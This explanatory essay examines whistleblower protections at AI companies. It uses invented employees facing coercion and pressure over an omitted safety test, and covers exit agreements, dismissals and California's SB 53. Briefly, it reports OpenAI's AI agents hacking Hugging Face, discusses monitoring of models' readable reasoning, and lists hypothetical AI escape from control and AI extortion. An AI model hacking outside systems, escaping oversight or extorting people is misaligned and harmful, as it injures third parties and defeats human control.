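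OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. If Ruth writes on Wednesday afternoon, she might hear back on Friday afternoon, about when the analyst expects the weights. The Integrity Line is open at all hours, according to the summary OpenAI (2026) published alongside the policy, but OpenAI may not act on reports at all hours.

The line would let Ruth ask anonymously how the company would treat someone in her position. OpenAI can reply through the line and has no access to data that would identify her. This may be the most useful thing in the policy for her. But the policy offers no leniency to people who report themselves, so whoever replies has no rule to cite. The company also can't take her off the servers while it doesn't know who she is, though it could restrict everyone who maintains them if it took an unsigned warning that seriously.

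Once Ruth gives her name, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager. Ruth's manager may therefore learn all the findings and help decide any punishment.

The company could use Ruth's confession against her. OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, so a company that dismissed Ruth could say it did so because of the leak, not the report. The policy doesn't stop the company from treating her report as evidence or giving it to the police. The earlier worked example assumed that the company had promised leniency, but Ruth has no such promise and must guess how lenient a few managers will be.

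An employee being coerced into copying model weights has one protection at OpenAI, which forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. The company couldn't punish her for refusing, though it would have little reason to.

Security staff might well treat a real employee in her position kindly, because they would want her help in finding the analyst and may have their own procedures for such cases. But she would have to decide whether to confess before knowing how they would treat her. A cheap improvement would be to add threats from outsiders to the list of subjects, with a security phone number that someone answers at night.

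### Owen under the same policy

The policy suits Owen better, provided he describes his complaint in the right way. If he calls the omitted test an AI safety concern, OpenAI encourages him to start with ordinary discussion at work, which means talking to the manager who threatened him. He can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line instead. Compliance then checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. If executives knew about the failed test and chose to leave it out, Compliance might conclude that the right people had made the decision and stop there.

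Owen would do better to report misconduct, which includes deliberate breaches of the company's AI safety policies, because a misconduct report leads to a proper investigation. He can probably report the manager's threat too, because OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns.

OpenAI also lets staff go to a regulator without telling the company, and promises not to punish them for it. In theory, this removes most of the force of the manager's threat. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies don't give employees enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means the company can dismiss staff without giving a reason. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy that protects staff beyond what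 the law already gives.

Whether Owen's identity stays secret depends partly on where he lives. In the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or details that could identify them, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. Owen needs this protection because only three people saw the test, so details of his report could identify him. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need to know, and his manager could claim to be one of them.

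AIWI still considers OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. When AIWI discussed the earlier version with OpenAI, the company said it was already working on a revision. One of the remaining gaps AIWI lists is that people who disagree with the outcome cannot appeal.

### Whose side the lawyers are on

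OpenAI staff can report misconduct to the legal department, and the company's lawyers also help to handle some reports. These lawyers act for the company, so when Owen tells them about the omitted test, they have to consider how much trouble it could cause their client. If the company later dismisses him and he sues, the same department organises the defence, and it will have had months to study his evidence.

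He may also be unable to find out what they said about him. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential conversations between lawyers and their clients out of court, and AIWI points out that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming it over discussions of a report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written when OpenAI's 2024 policy was still in force, criticised the legal department's role for the same reason.

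Ruth might make the worse mistake of assuming that a sympathetic company lawyer represents her. In the United States, the attorney-client privilege over their conversation normally belongs to the company, which can give her account to prosecutors.

Company lawyers can also help. They know which forms of retaliation are illegal and can stop an angry manager from committing one. They want much the same thing as Ruth does about the threat, because the company wants to keep its weights, but their interests conflict with hers over the leaked document. It is therefore practical to handle the threat and the leak separately. Security staff could deal with the threat at once, while someone outside the legal department handles the confession under rules the company has already announced.

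OpenAI has put Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and the review of reports. AIWI welcomed this but couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and senior executives. Anthropic's choice of its Responsible Scaling Officer to handle complaints creates a different conflict of interest. He probably understands a technical complaint better than a lawyer would, but he is being asked to find fault with a programme that he runs.

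AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. It cites this as a reason for caution about internal channels. But about three quarters of the people who won SEC rewards in 2021 had also started internally, so most retaliation cases would probably involve internal reports even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. Employers also find it hard to punish people they don't know have reported. The 95% figure doesn't show what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation, which an employee deciding whether to report internally would want to know.

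### What staff know and what they fear

AIWI surveyed staff at AI companies by sending a separate link for each company through its contacts, and later added a public call for responses. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from around the middle of 2025:

- 55% of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but didn't know it existed or where to find it.
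- The vast majority had received no training on it.
- More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

These percentages are hard to generalise from. AIWI recruited many respondents through people it already knew, and unanimous answers suggest a small or like-minded group. *AI Companies*, AIWI's page for its campaign on published policies, quotes respondents without giving their number. But people who agree to answer questions about whistleblowing are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so staff in general may know even less. The same selection could exaggerate how much staff distrust the authorities.

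One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. OpenAI's policy forbids some subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone, but exempts "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish Owen discreetly would presumably do so through feedback or performance management.

AIWI also interviewed current and former staff and contractors. Many didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took part in whistleblower training. If that is accurate, taking the training could itself draw suspicion. Another respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures.

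A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, should give better evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking and how they would report. Because every question is optional, including the employer's name, AIWI tries to screen out outsiders through recruitment links, questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction could deter nervous employees from taking part.

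*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited as a reason by 42%, and fear of losing equity by 40%.

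The headline figure covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and a single awkward meeting is enough for someone to be counted. It is probably better evidence of ordinary caution at work than of hidden dangers. The reasons are more informative, because a single employer's promise addresses only one of them. A company can promise to leave Owen's shares alone, but it has no control over whether its competitors hire him.

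Staff also judge a policy by what happens to colleagues. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection.

### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI, backed by more than 35 signatories, began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also wants them to publish results, such as how many reports they receive, how many people complain of retaliation and what share of people who report concerns later leave. The share who leave would be especially useful, since readers can conclude little from the number of reports alone.

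Such openness is fairly normal elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also argues that policies contain no trade secrets. That seems right for the procedures, though a company might reasonably keep its methods for investigating spies private.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy without a scandal forcing it to. Another company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

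AIWI presents publication mainly as a way for outsiders to check the companies, but it would also help against blackmail. Ruth could read a public policy at home, without leaving a record on her work laptop that she had looked up the rules on confession. The analyst could read it too, and if it clearly promised leniency, he would see that his target had a good alternative to obeying him and might try someone else. He would also learn which breaches the company doesn't forgive, but on balance publication probably helps, because a promise is useless to an employee who doesn't know about it.

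### Help from outside

Outside advisers are useful to Owen because they don't work for his manager. AIWI's Third Opinion service, launched in late 2024, lets staff anonymously question independent experts they help choose. Staff connect through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from, and don't have to reveal confidential information or their employer. Owen could ask whether a failure like the one he saw would normally belong in a published safety report, and avoid a dangerous and needless dispute if the answer is no.

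Some worrying results make sense only with details that Owen mustn't share, and if Owen leaves those details out of a question, the service's answer may be too vague to help.

Ruth needs her own lawyer, who owes her confidentiality and can tell her whether she has committed a crime before she confesses to anyone. AIWI puts people in touch with free legal help and specialist groups such as The Signals Network, Psst.org and the Government Accountability Project. Some of these groups can also arrange psychological counselling, and AIWI offers grants towards legal costs. These services exist mainly for people like Owen, and it is uncertain whether any of them could find Ruth a lawyer who knows about blackmail and trade secrets before her deadline on Friday.

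Some staff turn to each other. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the dangers of AI, employees at several companies used encrypted chats and private dinners to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). They have formed groups including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Acting together gives them some protection, since a company can't easily dismiss everyone who signs a letter. But these gatherings could also attract coercers. RAND warned that an attacker might pose as a campaigner who wants to slow AI down, and such an attacker could find many worried employees from rival companies in a single chat group.

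### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies and could become another route for raising concerns. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The evaluators publish their own findings, but both companies can remove some confidential information, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

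Even with those rights, Owen could talk to an evaluator in confidence only if the agreement let her refuse to name her sources and the company promised not to search messages or door records for them. A company that can require redactions presumably also sees the report before the public. If the report mentions the omitted test, his manager will again have three suspects, unless the evaluator routinely requests the raw results of every test and could have found the gap herself. The agreed scope of her work may not allow such requests.

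Staff may hold back even when promised confidentiality. The fears about blacklisting and equity in the Movchan poll also apply to talking to an evaluator, who can't protect anyone from either. Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work full-time inside banks, but METR's staff are there by agreement and lack the legal powers that bank examiners have. Koch similarly pointed out in 2025 that outside testers have a reason to avoid upsetting a company, because it can refuse them access in future.

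Evaluators may also need protection. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch for the podcast, was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. He says that he took his concerns about weak safety measures to OpenAI's board and that the company then dismissed him from the testing programme. Koch thought it was unclear whether evaluators could use the companies' internal whistleblowing channels. Anthropic's policy now seems to cover them, and OpenAI's covers anyone "providing services" to the company, which may or may not include independent evaluators.

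Ruth has little reason to go to an evaluator. An evaluator cannot lock her out of the servers or forgive the leak, and would become one more person who knows about it.

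## Contracts, equity and dismissal as pressure to stay silent

Owen's manager threatened him with dismissal, the loss of his shares and a lawsuit for breach of confidence. Employers have ordinary, lawful uses for all of these. They dismiss people who do bad work, grant shares so that staff will stay, and sue people who sell their secrets. This makes coercion by an employer harder to identify than coercion by a stranger using a false name.

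### Where bargaining ends

One useful test of coercion is whether refusing leaves the employee worse off than before the company made its demand. Suppose a departing engineer has no right to severance pay, and the company offers her $50,000 if she promises never to criticise it. She loses nothing by refusing, so this is a bargain. If the company instead threatens to cancel shares she has already earned unless she signs, she would lose something that was hers by refusing, so the company is coercing her.

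The test is harder to apply when the engineer's entitlements are unclear. If a company usually lets former staff sell their shares but excludes a critic, it withholds something she reasonably expected but may never have had a right to. An agreement that coerces nobody can also harm other people, for example if the engineer accepts money to stay silent about a dangerous model, so regulators have a reason to restrict some of these agreements.

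The companies have a good case for confidentiality, since a short conversation can give away a research secret. Even Anthropic, which has invited METR's evaluators in, tells its staff not to share model architectures (the internal designs of its models) with them because the risk of a leak is too high, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. RAND warns that an attacker might pose as a safety campaigner, so security teams also have a reason to look into unexplained contacts with outside groups, although most such contacts are presumably harmless.

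Harsh penalties for leaks can help a blackmailer, though. In the earlier worked example, the analyst's leverage over Ruth was 7.2 units. Suppose her contract also let the company cancel vested shares, worth 100 units to her, for any breach of confidentiality. On average, she would lose 176 units by refusing silently (80% of 220) and 132.8 by complying (20% of a penalty that has risen to 400, plus 30% of 176). The analyst's leverage would be the difference, 43.2 units, which is six times what it was. Unless the company also promised leniency to people who confess, a clause meant to protect its secrets would give Ruth more reason to hand them over.

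### How unsold shares give a company power

Suppose Owen's company granted him shares worth $1.6 million when he joined. They vest (become his) evenly over four years, and he has worked there for two and a half. He has $1 million in vested shares and $600,000 in unvested ones.

If the company dismisses him, he loses his salary and the unvested $600,000. Share grants normally work this way, so even a standard grant makes the threat of dismissal more serious.

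He owns the vested $1 million in shares, but he can't easily turn it into cash. The company is private, so he can't sell them on a stock exchange. He has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. The company decides when to hold one and, depending on the terms, who may take part.

When Owen leaves, the company hands him an exit agreement. If the company's rules let it cancel the vested shares of anyone who doesn't sign, the whole $1 million depends on his signature. The pressure can continue for years after he signs, because the company could threaten to take any shares he still holds if he breaks the agreement.

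An engineer at a listed company could have sold each batch of shares as it vested, and an employer finds it much harder to take back money in someone's bank account than unsold shares. Sayidali and colleagues argue that dependence on company-run share sales gives leading AI companies unusual leverage over their staff. This leverage grows with the share price. If the price triples, Owen has three times as much to lose by speaking about the same failed test.

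### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the fullest chronology of what followed. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He believed refusing had cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

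He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Even after he refused the exit agreement, the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing secrets. By refusing, he kept his freedom to express an opinion, and protecting model designs is a weak justification for taking that away.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported on the news site Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to accept a lifelong ban on criticising it. People who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. Those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. The company seems to have used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people signed.

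OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article, according to Piper, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly the next day that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, unless the obligation was mutual. Only five people have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them, though others may not have mentioned it.

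The memo also said that OpenAI had never cancelled any vested units, and Kokotajlo apparently kept his. This is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a threat that silences everyone never has to be carried out. Until somebody refused to sign, the secrecy clause also kept outsiders from learning how many people had given in.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) described it as a call to let researchers raise concerns both internally and with the public. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

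- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism
- to create an anonymous process for reporting concerns
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

Companies can grant the first three with little risk to security. The fourth is harder, because an employee who sincerely believes that a secret model design is dangerous could publish it and help every competitor. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests that they expected trouble even after the company backed down.

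Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. In July OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley followed with his own letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A group of senators also asked OpenAI how it would prevent the theft of a model and whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers, according to questions published by the Office of Senator Schatz. The SEC has not announced any action on the whistleblowers' complaint.

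### A dismissal in January 2026

Dismissals are much harder to interpret than the exit agreements, which put the threat in writing. In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, another Wall Street Journal report, says she had told colleagues she opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations. She also doubted that the company could keep teenagers away from the feature or that its measures against child exploitation material worked well enough.

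OpenAI told Beiermeister that it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague, and said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI dismissed her for objecting to the feature. Several other employees and members of an advisory council had also objected to it. If OpenAI wanted to punish objectors, it does not seem to have punished all of them, although a company might well single out the most senior.

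### The three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Both sides have spoken publicly about the dismissals and agree on much of what happened.

Balesni and Korbak had spent the summer arguing that companies should not build models whose reasoning people can't read. Current models write out many of their intermediate steps, which lets monitors check what they are planning, but some newer designs would do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

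Korbak had another reason to talk to outsiders. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak spoke to him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers and others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called all three researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

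OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies" on sensitive information and that their views on safety were irrelevant. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach that went beyond what the researchers had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator. It said Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

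In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything to The Information and say the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Greenblatt also denies being the source.

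Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, but it didn't. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

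In late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but no reply appears to be public. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition law (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). That case could make internal documents public, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals.

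### Telling retaliation from lawful dismissal

The employer holds most of the evidence in a case like this and often has decent reasons to keep it private. It can't publicly prove that someone leaked a model design without revealing something about the design, and it may owe the former employee some privacy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that such reasons may exist but thinks OpenAI's record justifies suspicion.

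A company may also have a less creditable reason to be vague about a dismissal. If it was criticised after explaining an earlier one, it may prefer to explain less next time, whether or not it has a good case. OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers. He also says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse.

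A company could also often find ordinary reasons to dismiss safety researchers, because they have access to sensitive information and much of their work involves talking to outsiders. If the rules are unclear, an investigator who looks hard enough will probably find a breach. Korbak says people all over Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as a basic precaution. It would be useful to know how OpenAI treated staff who did the same thing but had not criticised the company, but only OpenAI could make that comparison.

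Criticism alone can't explain the dismissals, because 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July to slow down, or "pace", the most advanced AI research, and OpenAI has not dismissed most of them. But Wang had coined the term, and Korbak and Balesni were among the company's best-known advocates of keeping models readable. These facts fit both retaliation against leading critics and an investigation of people who had many outside contacts. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

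The dismissals might have been legal even if the researchers' account is entirely correct. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who explains that California's whistleblower law covers reports to the government or within the company, but not disclosures to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks this is probably right, and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted fairly. Korbak's position is unusual, however, because his employer had assigned him to work with the private organisation in question.

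Formal complaints also produce few findings of retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates many retaliation claims for the US labour department, recorded 891 outcomes in favour of workers in 2023. According to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated in only 23 of them. The other 868 were settlements, which may compensate the worker but don't establish why the employer acted.

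### Do the threats silence people?

Nobody seems to have measured how willing OpenAI's staff were to raise concerns before and after October. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but they might confide in him. Current OpenAI staff said almost nothing publicly about the dismissals, perhaps because they were afraid, thought the company was right, or thought it unwise to discuss a personnel matter.

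The Movchan poll from the same month covered AI workers generally and has no earlier figures for comparison, so it can't show whether the dismissals had any effect.

The rules for outside assessors may directly discourage some staff from speaking up. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them, unless the company approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must be logged and that the assessors work on OpenAI's computers. These are understandable precautions against leaks, but they mean Owen couldn't safely tell Apollo's staff about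 the omitted test. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear written rules on working with outside safety groups. Such rules would help both honest staff and the security team, as long as they left some way to raise a concern without the company's approval.

The dismissals probably matter to people like Ruth too. In its October statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. An employee deciding whether to confess one would weigh that promise against Wang's story of reporting her own mistake within minutes and losing her job soon afterwards. OpenAI may have had other grounds for dismissing Wang, but a frightened employee can't see them. In the worked example, Ruth should report only if she thinks the company is at least 40% likely to keep its word, and such news could easily push her estimate below that.

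### Voiding agreements and punishing companies that use them

The federal bills now before Congress would void a silencing agreement when a company tries to use it against a whistleblower. This would help someone the company has already sued. Sayidali and colleagues object that it would do much less for an employee who is still deciding whether to speak, because she has to expect a lawsuit even if she would eventually win it.

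An employee may not know that she would win in court. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports, and that this can happen even when a court would probably refuse to enforce the agreements, because employees don't realise it. Some added that the cost of a lawyer deters people from finding out. Sayidali and colleagues cite this as a GAO finding, but it is a summary of expert opinion and doesn't measure the size of the effect. The effect is still plausible, and OpenAI's agreements are a fair illustration. Hundreds of well-paid people who could afford lawyers seem to have signed them, although their legal force was doubtful.

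The SEC goes further in Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. A company can break the rule just by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement and nobody is silenced. This fits the problem better, because such agreements work mainly by deterring people from speaking, before anyone goes to court.

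The SEC brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reporting between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024, an average of between two and three a year across every company it can reach. Eleven came in the 2024 fiscal year, a record, and the largest penalty was $18 million. A large AI company could pay that without much trouble, so the publicity may be the greater deterrent. The rule also covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. An agreement that clearly allowed those communications but forbade an employee to tell another agency about a dangerous model might comply.

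Another approach is to require every confidentiality agreement to state plainly that staff may report to the government. Similarly, OSHA refuses to close a retaliation complaint if the settlement would stop the worker from reporting to officials in future. But somebody will also have to check that companies' agreements include the wording, because even a government agency can overlook its own legal duty. Government Executive (2026) reports that, in a review of secrecy agreements at the US National Security Agency, all five agreements labelled as such lacked the whistleblower wording the law now requires, and four did not mention whistleblower protection at all.

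### Naming equity in the law

None of these measures clearly protects Owen's shares. The pending bills forbid retaliation in general terms, and Sayidali and colleagues think a court might not count taking back equity as retaliation. A judge could also decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, so that whistleblowers wouldn't have to spend years in court over the question. Researchers have studied the effects of protecting whistleblowers' income in other industries, but a salary is much easier to replace than shares that only one company can issue.

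One sentence in the law may not be enough if it covers only clawbacks. Owen's company could leave his $1 million untouched but never invite him to a tender offer. The law should also forbid companies from excluding someone from a share sale because of a protected report, and it could use the price in the most recent sale to calculate what the company owes him. Companies would still need the right to recover shares from people who steal from them, or a thief could protect his shares by filing a report first.

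This would considerably weaken the threat from Owen's manager if Owen takes his concern to someone the law recognises. It would do almost nothing for Ruth, whose shares are safe only if the company's promise of leniency covers them.

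## What whistleblower law covers

The United States has no general federal law protecting private employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for railways, food safety, finance and other industries, but none for AI, so staff at AI companies depend mostly on the law of the state where they work, which for many is California. A bill now before Congress would add federal protection, and people who work in the European Union already have a broader law.

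How far these laws help against coercion depends on who makes the threat and what the victim would have to reveal. Ruth and Owen, who both work in California, cover two combinations. Two more invented people at the same company cover others:

- Marta works there through a staffing agency. She sees a message on a colleague's phone from someone who threatens to hurt his son unless he hands over research notes.
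- Colin runs the chatbot's databases. Two years ago he secretly read his former wife's conversations. Another engineer found out and now wants Colin to open other users' records for him.

Nobody has threatened Marta and she has nothing to confess, but her report might rescue her colleague. Colin has more to confess than Ruth, and no coercer tricked him into what he did.

### California's general law

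California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks section 1102.5 as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies.

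The section may protect Ruth more than one would expect, because blackmail is a crime and the lawbreaker doesn't have to be the employer. In 2015 a California appeals court upheld a verdict for a dental worker whose employer had dismissed her after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. By the same reasoning, Ruth's company probably couldn't punish her for telling the police, or its own security team, that a stranger was extorting her, though it could still punish her for sending him the planning document.

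The rules of proof are fairly generous to employees. An employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer then has to prove by strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024, California courts have also presumed retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique of the federal bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that Congress should copy the 90-day rule. The rule would help most when an angry manager retaliates at once, since a more careful manager could wait until the 90 days have passed.

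Section 1102.5 has two large gaps. It covers employees but not contractors, so Marta would have to persuade a court that she was really an employee, which is easier for someone who has worked full-time for one company for years. It also covers only reports of breaches of law. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids that, the section doesn't protect the tester if they tell the government.

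Trade secrets create a related problem, because the section exempts action an employer takes against someone who breaches the confidentiality of its trade secrets. The 2016 federal immunity reduces this problem, but it covers only people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers in order to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Owen could therefore safely give a regulator the missing test records if he suspected that the company had broken the law, but he would be much less safe if he thought it had merely been reckless.

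### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as past the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as past both, from public information available that month, though more companies have presumably passed each since.

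The law helps whistleblowers partly by placing new duties on companies, because any employee who reports a breach of these duties can rely on section 1102.5. Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and they must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

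Before 2026, Owen might have struggled to name a law that his company broke by leaving out a failed test. Under SB 53, the omission may now be an illegal misleading statement if the test concerned a catastrophic risk and the company is large enough. His manager's demand for silence would then be a demand to help conceal a breach of state law. SB 53 would probably not help him if the model had failed a test of something else, such as whether it encourages vulnerable users to depend on it.

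The second part of the law protects reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, but with tight limits. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
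- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

An AI system that blackmailed an executive over an affair would be committing extortion in this sense, but the harm would fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A cyberattack that a person ordered the model to carry out doesn't count under the second heading, however much damage it does.

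Only "covered employees" may report such dangers under this part. These are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include the theft of model weights if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team. Ruth maintains the servers that hold the weights, so she could be covered under the broad reading but not the narrow one.

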